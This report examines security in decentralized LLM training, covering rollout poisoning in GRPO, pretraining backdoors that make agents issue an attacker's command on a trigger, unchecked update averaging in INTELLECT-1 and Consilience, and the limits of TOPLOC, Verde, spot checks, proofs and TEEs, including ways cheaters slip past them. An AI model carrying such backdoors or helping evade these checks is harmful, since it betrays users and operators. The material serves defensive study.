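After pretraining, developers often improve a model by having it attempt math or coding problems and training it to imitate its successful attempts. Each attempt is called a rollout. In a popular method called GRPO, the model produces a group of rollouts for each problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward r, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then weights rollout i by its advantage:

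Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The method suits decentralized training because peers can exchange rollouts as plain text, which takes far less bandwidth than gradients.

The checker scores only the final answer, but the advantage applies to every word of the rollout. Suppose an attacker writes three of 12 rollouts and gets them right, while the nine honest ones are wrong. Each of the attacker's rollouts then has an advantage of 1.73, and the honest peers' models learn from all of its text, including anything malicious the attacker inserted. If six of the honest rollouts are also right, the advantage falls to 0.58, so the attack weakens as the honest models improve.

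Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four peers, one of them malicious, each training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They tried two defenses. In the first, a likelihood check, honest peers run each rollout through their own copy of the model and reject it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judges each rollout and withholds the reward from any it considers wrong or malicious.

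| Behavior the attacker planted | Success with no defense | Likelihood check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Did not stop it | Worked only after about 50 steps |
| Code that loads the attacker's software library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

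The phrase spread to almost all the honest models' rollouts within 40 training steps. Attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. Hiding the correct answers from peers made little difference, since the attacker could usually use the model to work them out.

Both defenses have limitations. The likelihood check requires all peers to have the same model. The judge rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions that came with the math dataset. A larger judge was not reliably better. The version with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the rollouts containing the planted phrase, while the 14-billion version accepted under 4%. None of the attackers tried to get around the defenses, and Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text designed to fool the judge.

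An attack's success also depends on how the operator distributes problems. The phrase attack failed at very low attacker fractions when all peers worked on the same problems. When peers chose their own problems, the false-sum attack lost little strength as attackers became rarer, because the attacker wrote every rollout in its groups and no honest rollouts competed with them.

Centralized training has a similar weakness. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the reinforcement learning data, without hurting performance on harmless tasks.

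### From poisoned documents to poisoned updates

An attacker can also influence a model without joining the run, since language models learn from web pages that anyone can publish. To measure how many poisoned documents this takes, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). They found that 250 were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

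This result is a warning for decentralized runs because it suggests that a large amount of honest work does not necessarily counteract a backdoor. The robust aggregation bounds depend on the fraction of attackers, but for backdoors, the number of times the model receives poison may matter more. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. If the same is true of poisoned updates, a peer with a small but steady share of a long run could succeed. This is still a guess, because their experiments covered only poisoned data.

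If peers choose their own training text, an attacker can also pass the checks on peers by correctly computing gradients on poisoned documents, because recomputing its work would reveal no error. BTARD prevents this by assigning every batch from a shared dataset. But if that dataset contains poisoned documents, honest peers will compute the harmful gradients too.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't translate into a number of updates. A document can affect the model only through ordinary training, but a malicious peer has more freedom. In federated learning, *FedGraph* (2026) notes, such a peer chooses its data, how it trains and what it uploads. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does. An attacker might therefore need far fewer than 250 updates, but it might also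 need more, because an operator can clip, score or reject an update and ban the peer that sent it.

The party that combines the updates can also plant a backdoor, and vetting the peers would not prevent it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) demonstrates this attack in federated fine-tuning of models with 8 billion parameters.

### Why convergence is not security

Operators usually judge a run by its loss curve and its scores on standard tests. These measures readily expose attacks like those of Lu and colleagues, which pushed perplexity into the thousands, but they are poor at detecting backdoors.

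In the clearest example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Souly and colleagues had left open whether backdoors from pretraining would survive this kind of further training, and in the 4-billion-parameter model one did. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 92.7% of the requests that contained it, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%.

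After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues conclude that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal the backdoor.

A run that converges therefore shows that nobody derailed it. It does not show that nobody planted hidden behavior in the model.

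A good final loss in a public run does not show that the defense worked unless the operator knows how many hostile peers took part and what they attempted. It also does not show that a determined attacker tried to disrupt the run. With no attackers present, the test model in *SENTINEL* reached a loss of 3.82 whether or not the verifiers were running. An operator could learn more by adding a known number of its own hostile peers, as these experiments did. This would measure the defense against known attacks, but a backdoor from an unknown attacker would still be hard to find because the operator would not know which trigger to test.

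## INTELLECT-1 and Consilience: approved participants only

An operator that can't detect a hostile peer can still try to keep it out. Two of the largest decentralized runs before Covenant-72B took this approach. Prime Intellect, a startup that began as a marketplace for computing power, trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Nous Research, a developer of openly available models, trained Consilience in 2025 on its own network, Psyche. Both companies promoted training that anyone could join, but Lidin and colleagues class both runs as whitelisted, meaning that only approved participants could join.

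### How INTELLECT-1 handled failed peers

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 companies and individuals supplied machines across three continents. At most 14 servers took part at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the run peaked at 112 GPUs.

The peers used DiLoCo. They trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then rounded their pseudo-gradients to 8 bits and averaged them. The exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the peers were in the United States and 469 seconds when spread around the world.

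Every peer sent a heartbeat signal to a central store every two seconds. The software dropped any peer that was silent for six seconds, and if a peer vanished during an exchange, the others tried again without it. This worked when peers left one at a time, but when four of 12 disappeared at once, training became less stable and the team restored a saved copy of the model.

The team also paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes while each new peer downloaded the model. Training still worked if the other peers continued during the download, but the new peer's loss rose slightly in its first steps, so the team took the cautious option and paused. This was practical because new peers arrived only every few days. A dozen separate arrivals a day would have stopped training for six to 12 hours.

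### What a dishonest peer could have done

A heartbeat shows only that a peer is running, so it can't confirm that the peer's work is correct. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check for false updates, and their algorithm takes a plain average, which one attacker who knows the other peers' updates can set to any value. INTELLECT-1 would have made this easier because its peers exchanged updates in a ring, each adding its numbers to a running total before passing it on. In a standard ring exchange, each peer is the last to add to one portion of the model, so it sees the sum of everyone else's numbers for that portion before adding its own. With 12 peers, one attacker could choose the exact result for a twelfth of the parameters.

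The ring also rules out the simplest defenses. Peers mostly receive running totals rather than one another's updates, so they can't take a median or apply Krum without changing how they communicate.

The compression step cut off values more than six standard deviations from the mean, but each sender calculated the mean and standard deviation from its own numbers. An attacker who multiplied its whole update by 1,000 would have raised the cutoff by the same factor.

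Jaghouar and colleagues report no attack, and nothing in the model's quality suggests one. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. But the run's only protection against a false update was the choice of peers.

### How Prime Intellect chose its peers

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone to contribute compute and participate". It directed contributors to the company's own platform and promised that using their own hardware would become easier "later on". The launch partners included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the AI company Arcee. The technical report also thanks individual contributors, some only by online nickname, so not all contributors were established organizations.

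Every machine also had to join a virtual private network. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that their communication software required one and that the network encrypted the traffic. It keeps outsiders from tampering with the exchange but doesn't protect against a dishonest member.

Prime Intellect gave no admission criteria or reason for approving peers in either document. A rival project's paper, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, offers an explanation. It argues that INTELLECT-1 and similar runs used "vetted contributors" and left incentives and quality control in open networks unsolved.

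Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, let strangers generate rollouts but not train the model. In its launch post, the company credited a new verification method with allowing it to "truly open up participation". This suggests that the lack of verification had been an obstacle to open participation, although the company did not say so about INTELLECT-1. The next steps in *INTELLECT-1 Release* were more computers, economic incentives and a more efficient training system for larger models, with no mention of security.

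Most volunteers could not have taken part even if admission had been open. Quinque and colleagues point out that holding the whole model and the optimizer state in practice takes a server with several GPUs. A home connection would also have been too slow. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a peer would have needed about 45 minutes for each exchange, longer than the 38 minutes of training before it. Prime Intellect could have admitted everyone who met these requirements and still had few unknown peers.

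### Consilience and the role of the blockchain

In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research described its plan to train Consilience, a larger model than INTELLECT-1 with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on about 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the target. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models were trained at about 1,000 times the scale of runs like these.

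Psyche used the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, to coordinate training. A coordinator program on the blockchain kept the list of participants, moved the run from one phase to the next and supplied the random numbers used to assign training data. If enough peers reported that a participant had stopped responding, the coordinator removed it and others redid its share. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many of Nous's researchers, who knew the cryptocurrency business well, had opposed adding a blockchain until a breakthrough in decentralized training changed their minds.

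The blockchain made the run's records public and hard to alter, but it could not be used to check whether an update was correct. The coordinator also picked random peers as witnesses, who recorded which results they had received in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that shows whether an item is probably in a set. The filter could indicate that a peer had delivered something, but a file of random numbers would also have counted as a delivery.

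One setting in Psyche's compression might have limited the damage from a false update. Peers sent only the most important parts of each update, and this setting reduced every value they sent to its sign, plus or minus one. An attacker could still reverse the signs, but could not overwhelm the other peers with enormous numbers, provided those peers' software rejected anything in the wrong format. Nous introduced the setting to save bandwidth and did not present it as a defense.

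### The checks that Nous planned

Nous wrote that it had a theoretical model for verification but that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". It planned to give two peers the same data and compare their results. These would not match exactly, because of rounding and slight differences between the peers' copies of the model. Nous therefore had to measure how much honest peers normally disagree and flag anything outside that range.

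It proposed three measures:

- the overlap between the sets of values that the two peers sent
- the total numerical difference between them
- the number of positions at which they differ

An attacker might fool any one of these, for example by making changes that cancel out in the total, so Nous intended to use all three together.

The limit is hard to set because the network rejects honest peers if it is too strict and, Nous warned, leaves training open to "subtle and consistent influence by attackers" if it is too loose. *A Little Is Enough* had shown six years earlier how much damage an attacker can do within the normal range of variation. Nous wrote that someone still had to measure how far such an attacker could push a Psyche run.

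### Why Nous approved its peers

Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says, "To begin with, Testnet compute will be whitelisted." A testnet is a trial version of a blockchain network. Nous would screen providers "in a centralized (trusted) environment" and move to a permissionless network over time. An earlier test run with a 15-billion-parameter model used machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other commercial providers.

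Nous never explained why it needed the whitelist, but its announcements suggest several possible reasons. One is security, since Nous used the word "trusted" and verification was still an unsolved problem. Another is reliability, since the goals for the testnet included better handling of failures and incomplete work. A third is that the software was unfinished, with core functions still "in active development". Bandwidth is the least likely reason, because Nous presented its compression method as having solved that problem and asked only that peers deliver their work in reasonable time. The whitelist alone is weak evidence that security was the deciding factor, because a company testing new software would probably start with partners it knew even if no one ever attacked it.

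The four questions about openness give similar answers for the two runs:

| Question | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Approved contributors with eight-GPU servers | Providers on Nous's whitelist |
| Which tasks may they do? | Train the whole model | Train the whole model, act as witnesses, save copies of the model |
| Who checks the work? | Nobody; a central store checks only that peers are running | Witnesses check delivery; Nous had only planned checks on correctness |
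| Who can exclude a peer or stop the run? | Software drops silent peers; Prime Intellect decided when to go back to a saved copy | The coordinator removes silent peers; Nous set the whitelist and decided what to train next |

The blockchain changed who kept the records, but Nous still decided who could join.

### Psyche after Consilience

Nous moved on from Consilience well before the run reached 20 trillion tokens. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous said that Consilience had proved internet training could work at this size and that model quality was now the priority. It planned to use Psyche to run a series of smaller experiments on training data and to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The last Consilience files on the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page date from August 14, 2025, and the newer models there in early October were 4-billion-parameter data tests. Lidin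 and colleagues called the run "ongoing" in 2026, but that was probably out of date.

The unfinished model scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and both were far behind Covenant-72B. The low score doesn't imply sabotage, because Nous had stopped early in a very long training plan and had deliberately left out the final stage on selected data that usually raises test scores.

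Nous described the new runs as taking place "fully in the open" with "no human intermediary", but it did not say whether unapproved peers could join them. In October 2025, a user on the Nous Research forum asked about the odds of contributing with an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU. Even without a whitelist, the card could not have contributed to a model like Consilience, because it has 32 gigabytes of memory and 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

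In May 2026, the newest post on Nous Research's forum page *Updates & Announcements* was from October 9, 2025, and was about Psyche's future directions. Nous had not announced there that the permissionless stage had begun, though the lack of new posts does not mean that the network has shut down. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a model that the company released in November 2026, which it made by further training a model from Alibaba.

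### Prime Intellect moves to a single cluster

Prime Intellect changed course more visibly. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The training ran on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, whose machines communicated at 400 gigabits per second, at least 100 times faster than INTELLECT-1's peers.

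Senghaas and colleagues don't say why they stopped training over the internet. They explain why a cluster needs fast links (the slowest machine in an exchange holds up all the others), but they don't discuss untrusted peers. They plan to do more reinforcement learning, cover a wider range of tasks and develop agents that can work for longer, but they don't mention returning to volunteers' computers. Epoch AI nevertheless thought that the run's success would pave the way for larger decentralized runs.

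The software did not require a single location. During reinforcement learning, 44 of the 60 servers in use only generated rollouts, which Senghaas and colleagues note can be done across several clusters. The cloud company Nebius reports in *Prime Intellect* that Prime Intellect generates rollouts on every available cluster and then collects them for centralized training. Work can be spread over rented clusters this way without opening it to strangers.

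Outsiders could still contribute tasks through Prime Intellect's public registry, where anyone can publish problems for reinforcement learning along with the code that scores a model's answers. The registry had more than 500 entries by the time of INTELLECT-3, which used only a small share of them. Badly designed or malicious scoring code could teach a model the wrong behavior, but the operator can inspect it before training starts, which is much easier than checking a pseudo-gradient in the middle of a run.

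The company's business also gives it reasons to run its own clusters. In its original plan, Prime Intellect (2024) put a marketplace for computing power first and a decentralized protocol for collectively owned models fourth. By October 2026, when *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) described the company's coding agent, the company's website offered training, inference (running finished models) and computing power. The research firm Sacra reports in *prime intellect* that customers had run more than 10,000 training jobs on the company's hosted platform by the time the platform officially launched.

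On the website of its investor Intel Capital, Prime Intellect says that businesses want to train open models on their own products and that "the infrastructure to do this hasn't existed outside frontier labs". It trains its own models partly to prove that the system it sells works. Prime Intellect would have this commercial reason to build a hosted service even if it had a perfect defense against Byzantine peers.

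## INTELLECT-2 and Verde: opening the work that can be checked

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with approved peers and INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. For INTELLECT-2, which came between them in 2025, it let strangers do the work that it could check with little computation and kept the rest on machines it trusted. The startup Gensyn developed a more general method called Verde, which can check almost any computation, including training, but requires at least two providers to do the same job.

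### How INTELLECT-2 divided the work

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. Prime Intellect divided the work among three groups of machines:

- Workers, which anyone could supply, downloaded the current model and generated rollouts.
- Trusted validators checked the rollouts.
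- A trusted cluster trained the model on the rollouts that passed and sent out the new version.

To join, a contributor installed software that tested the machine and registered it on a public ledger. Prime Intellect's central orchestrator then invited the machine to start work. In its report, the company thanks 18 contributors, mostly by online nickname.

Rollout generation suits slow connections because workers never exchange data with one another. Sending each new 62-gigabyte version of the model to workers took 14 minutes on average, but they could keep generating rollouts with a slightly older version in the meantime. In a test on a smaller model, rollouts from versions up to four updates old worked as well as fresh ones.

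The open role, generating rollouts, also took the most computation. It used about 4.5 times as much as training on the rollouts, so workers did roughly four-fifths of the run's computing. That share excludes the original pretraining, in which the workers had no part.

The gains were small. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a coding test rose from 66.1 to 67.8. It became slightly worse at following instructions. Prime Intellect says the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already received extensive reinforcement learning.

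### What TOPLOC records and the validator recomputes

A worker could save money by generating rollouts with a smaller model, or do harm by using an altered one. To detect such substitutions, Prime Intellect used a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) describe in *TOPLOC*.

Before a language model chooses each token, its last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state. A different model or prompt would produce different numbers, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the computation. Storing all of them would take 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. TOPLOC reduces this to 258 bytes:

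1. Once every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 largest values in the hidden state and notes their positions.
2. It treats each position and value as a point on a graph and calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial's coefficients, together with one number needed to decode them, form the proof.
3. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest values.
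4. It evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

The validator works faster than the worker because it already has the whole text. The worker must generate one token at a time and read the model from memory for each one, while the validator can process all the tokens together. Prime Intellect says checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives three to five times as typical for this kind of processing.

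The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between GPUs. Rounding has the least effect on large values, so TOPLOC uses only those. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas are too far apart on average.

| Difference between worker and validator | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
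|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the model's attention layers | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the differences between honest machines, so the lack of false alarms is not an independent result. The substitutions they tested were also simple, and none was designed to fool the method.

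In INTELLECT-2, producing the proofs slowed workers by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute, and workers could not tell which files the validators would check. If a file failed, the training cluster ignored it, and the protocol removed the worker and confiscated its deposit, a penalty known in blockchain systems as "slashing".

### Cheats that remain possible

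A TOPLOC proof shows that the right model processed a text, but the text could have come from another source. An attacker can write a rollout by hand, run it through the correct model and submit a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability" and say they cannot establish that the model generated the text. Similarly, a lazy worker can generate the text with a small model and use the large one only for the proof.

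Prime Intellect added several checks to make this harder:

- A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted determined which problems it received, so it could not choose easy ones.
- A rollout had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%. This kept workers from saving time by stopping early.
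- The validator examined how probable the model found each token. Text from a smaller model contains a telltale cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero.
- Files had to load correctly, and the numbers in them had to fall within set bounds.

The token check works best on rollouts generated entirely by another model. If a worker generated most of a rollout honestly and inserted one malicious sentence, only a few tokens would look improbable, and the rollout might pass. Prime Intellect gives no error rate for this check.

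A worker could also generate many genuine rollouts and submit only those with a trait it wanted the model to learn, such as needless length. Each one would pass verification because the model did generate it.

The rewards may have been easier to falsify. Workers ran the model's code on their own machines to see whether it solved the problem, then reported the reward. The only check on reported rewards that Prime Intellect describes is that they fell within bounds, and a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would pass it. The training cluster could have recalculated the math rewards from the known answers with little compute, but the report doesn't say that it did.

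Workers also reported advantage values, so one worker probably generated all the rollouts in each group. The false-sum attack by Blagoev and colleagues worked in this arrangement even when attackers were rare.

TOPLOC is also weak at detecting small changes to the model. Prime Intellect says that it reliably detects quantized models, which store their parameters with fewer digits to save memory, but Ong and colleagues report only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Karvonen and colleagues say that the method's single threshold fails to detect quantization. A slightly less precise model does little damage, but Ong and colleagues also say that light fine-tuning is hard to detect, and such fine-tuning might be enough to teach a worker's model a malicious habit.

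Karvonen and colleagues propose to check the choice of tokens directly. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the text is. If the operator also sets the seed that generates the noise, the worker has almost no choice about what to write. The validator repeats the calculation and measures how far each submitted token falls short of the winning token.

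In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit model almost perfectly. If the operator sets the seeds, this check should stop most handwritten and selectively submitted rollouts, but it would not verify the rewards.

INTELLECT-2 shows that the checks had low enough overhead for a real run. But Prime Intellect doesn't report how many files failed or how many workers it removed, so the run provides little evidence of how well the checks work against determined cheaters.

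### Verde: finding the first wrong operation

Checking rollouts takes little compute, but training has no similar shortcut, so someone has to repeat the work to check it. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) do this without relying on a trusted party to repeat all of it. The client sends the same job to two or more providers and investigates only if their results differ.

Verde builds on an idea from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. If two computers run the same program from the same state and end in different states, there must be a first step at which they diverged. A referee can settle the dispute by repeating only that step, so it needs far less computing power than the providers.

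Suppose that two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and return different results:

1. Each provider has saved 20 checkpoints along the way and sends the referee a hash of each one. The referee looks for the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The providers repeat those 400 steps with a checkpoint every 20, then repeat the disputed 20 with a checkpoint at every step. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
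3. Within that step, the providers send a hash for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication or part of the optimizer update. The referee finds the first operation for which the hashes differ.
4. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee checks which version matches the hashes they had already agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation itself.

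The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. They can reduce this to about 1% by saving 100 checkpoints, but that raises the storage needed for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

If at least one provider on a job is honest, the referee will always accept its result. This is a much weaker condition than the honest majority that robust aggregation requires. But if all the providers submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they are all dishonest and disagree, the referee exposes every provider except one and accepts that provider's false result.

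In an open network, a single party could register many accounts and hope to receive both copies of a job. If attackers hold a fraction δ of the accounts and the client picks k at random, the chance that all k belong to attackers is about

δᵏ

With 10% of the accounts, attackers would control both providers for about one job in 100. A run with 10,000 jobs would give them around 100 chances to submit false work unopposed. A third provider would reduce this to about ten, but would require another full copy of the work. Verde therefore still needs protection against Sybil attacks. Arun and colleagues call for a large pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for example by renting from the same data center.

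### How RepOps makes different GPUs agree

Verde's hashes, like BTARD's, match only if honest providers produce exactly the same numbers, and ordinary GPUs often don't. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

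GPUs split long sums among many processors, and different GPU models combine the pieces in different orders, which can change the rounded result. Under Verde, two honest providers with different GPUs could therefore end up in a dispute, and the referee would wrongly find one of them dishonest.

Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of addition. In a matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU calculate these sums in parallel but adds the products within each one in a fixed order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe other reasons devices get different results in *OPEN-1B*. Apple's GPUs, for instance, treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. RepOps makes every device round them to zero.

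Restricting the order makes GPUs slower, especially with small models or older hardware. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard PyTorch, the most common software for training models:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 67% |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | T4 (older and smaller) | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 | 312% |
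| Running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 98% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the 8-billion-parameter model | A100 | 126% |

These figures understate the overhead for a modern training run, because both sides of the comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, while developers normally train large models in faster 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Donaghy and colleagues found that matrix multiplications for Open-1B ran several times slower than with PyTorch's usual 16-bit version.

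The first version of RepOps also worked on only one GPU at a time. Gensyn overcame this limit with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that it released in September 2026. The training cluster combined gradients in a fixed order and read the training data in the same sequence regardless of the number of GPUs. Anyone can replay a training step on one ordinary computer, including an Apple machine, and compare the result bit for bit with the published run.

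Replaying the whole run would take a single volunteer far too long, so Gensyn asks many auditors to check different steps. An altered step that nobody replays would go unnoticed. Gensyn also did the training itself, so Open-1B is evidence that outsiders can audit a run, but not that they can safely contribute to one. Still, it removes a major obstacle to using Verde for training on several GPUs.

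### Where Gensyn uses these methods

Gensyn has mostly applied its checks to running models rather than training them. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system that uses Verde to verify the decisions of AI models that grade answers. The system's first use was a game in which other models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. In April 2026, Gensyn launched Delphi, a prediction market platform on which "verifiable AI models" decide outcomes (Gensyn, 2026).

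Gensyn had also run RL Swarm, a network for reinforcement learning over the internet. By late 2026, the company's documentation listed it as an archived product with no official swarms running. Its current tool, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), uses RepOps to reproduce the output of models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't train them. *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, listed "auditable training" as a goal for the third quarter of 2026, when Open-1B appeared. Gensyn hasn't described a live run in which Verde checks training by strangers.

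### The cost of redundancy and spot checks

Giving every job to two providers doubles the computation before RepOps adds any overhead. On an A100, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) as much total GPU time as training it once with standard 32-bit software. On a T4, it would take about 9.5 times as much.

Checking a random share q of the results is much cheaper. If each check repeats the full job, the total computation rises by a fraction q. But the chance of catching one false result is also only q, and the chance of catching at least one of m false results is

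1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

At q = 5%, a cheater would have to submit 59 false results before the chance of detection reached 95%. A worker who fakes everything would soon be caught, but an attacker who needs only a few malicious contributions has a good chance of finishing undetected.

Penalties can make up for infrequent checks if the cheater's aim is money. Suppose that a false result is worth g if it gets through and costs the cheater P if a validator catches it. Cheating loses money on average when

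qP > (1 − q)g

With q = 5%, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. A modest deposit can therefore deter someone who wants to avoid paying for an hour of GPU time, but probably not a determined saboteur.

INTELLECT-2 had an advantage because checking a rollout takes less time than generating it. If checking is 100 times faster, validating every file adds 1% to the computing time. If it is three to five times faster, validation adds 20% to 33%. In either case, an operator could practically check every file, whereas checking every gradient would take far more computing time.

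### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography can be used to check a computation without repeating it or involving a second provider. The provider produces a short mathematical proof that it followed the agreed program, and anyone can verify the proof in a fraction of a second. But producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program, according to Arun and colleagues.

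Proving training takes a particularly large amount of computation because the proof must cover the backward pass and the optimizer at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., October 2026) still described proofs of full training as "prohibitively expensive" for language models. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, one machine would need more than six years to prove 235,000 steps, as many as DeepSeek-V3 took, and DeepSeek-V3 is tens of thousands of times larger than the image model.

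Researchers have reduced the computation needed for proofs by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only training in which the original model stays fixed and a small add-on changes. Its proofs take about 17 to 31 seconds per step, so proving 10,000 steps would still take two to four days.

Liang and colleagues' method checks a finished model's test score, not its training. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Liang and colleagues estimate from measurements of the main operations that this would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof could expose a developer who exaggerates a model's abilities. Like other tests on ordinary text, it could miss a backdoor, and they warn against treating it as a general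 guarantee of safety.

Full proofs may become feasible. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible* (2026), which *Training Witnesses* (2026) cites. For now, the published systems for proving training steps handle only small models or small changes to larger ones.

Secure hardware is much faster, but it requires trust in the chip. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can sign a certificate stating which program it ran. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) shows how a TEE can check an ordinary GPU that does most of the computation. The TEE holds the trusted copy of the model, recalculates gradients at randomly chosen steps and stops training if the GPU's results differ too much from its own. Like other spot checks,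 this is much better at catching frequent cheating than a single false step.

Anyone who relies on the certificate must trust the manufacturer, its signing keys and the design of the protected software. They must also assume that the owner cannot break into the chip, a strong assumption when the owner is a stranger with unlimited physical access. Flaws in the surrounding software alone can defeat the protection. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that completely bypassed the integrity check in Soter, a system that uses a TEE to protect a model while it runs.

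### Correct work can still be harmful

All these methods compare a provider's work with a specification, so they offer no protection against a faulty specification. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville write that "A receipt is not a lie detector": the certificates their tool produces confirm which model and inputs produced an output, but can't confirm that the inputs were truthful.

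The same applies to training data. Open-1B's auditors can detect training on text that Gensyn did not declare, but poisoned documents in the declared dataset would pass the audit, as they would pass BTARD's checks.

Verification also does not restrict what the operator can train the model to do. Verde protects a client from dishonest providers, and it would work equally well for a client training a model to write malware. The providers could detect this only by examining the job themselves.

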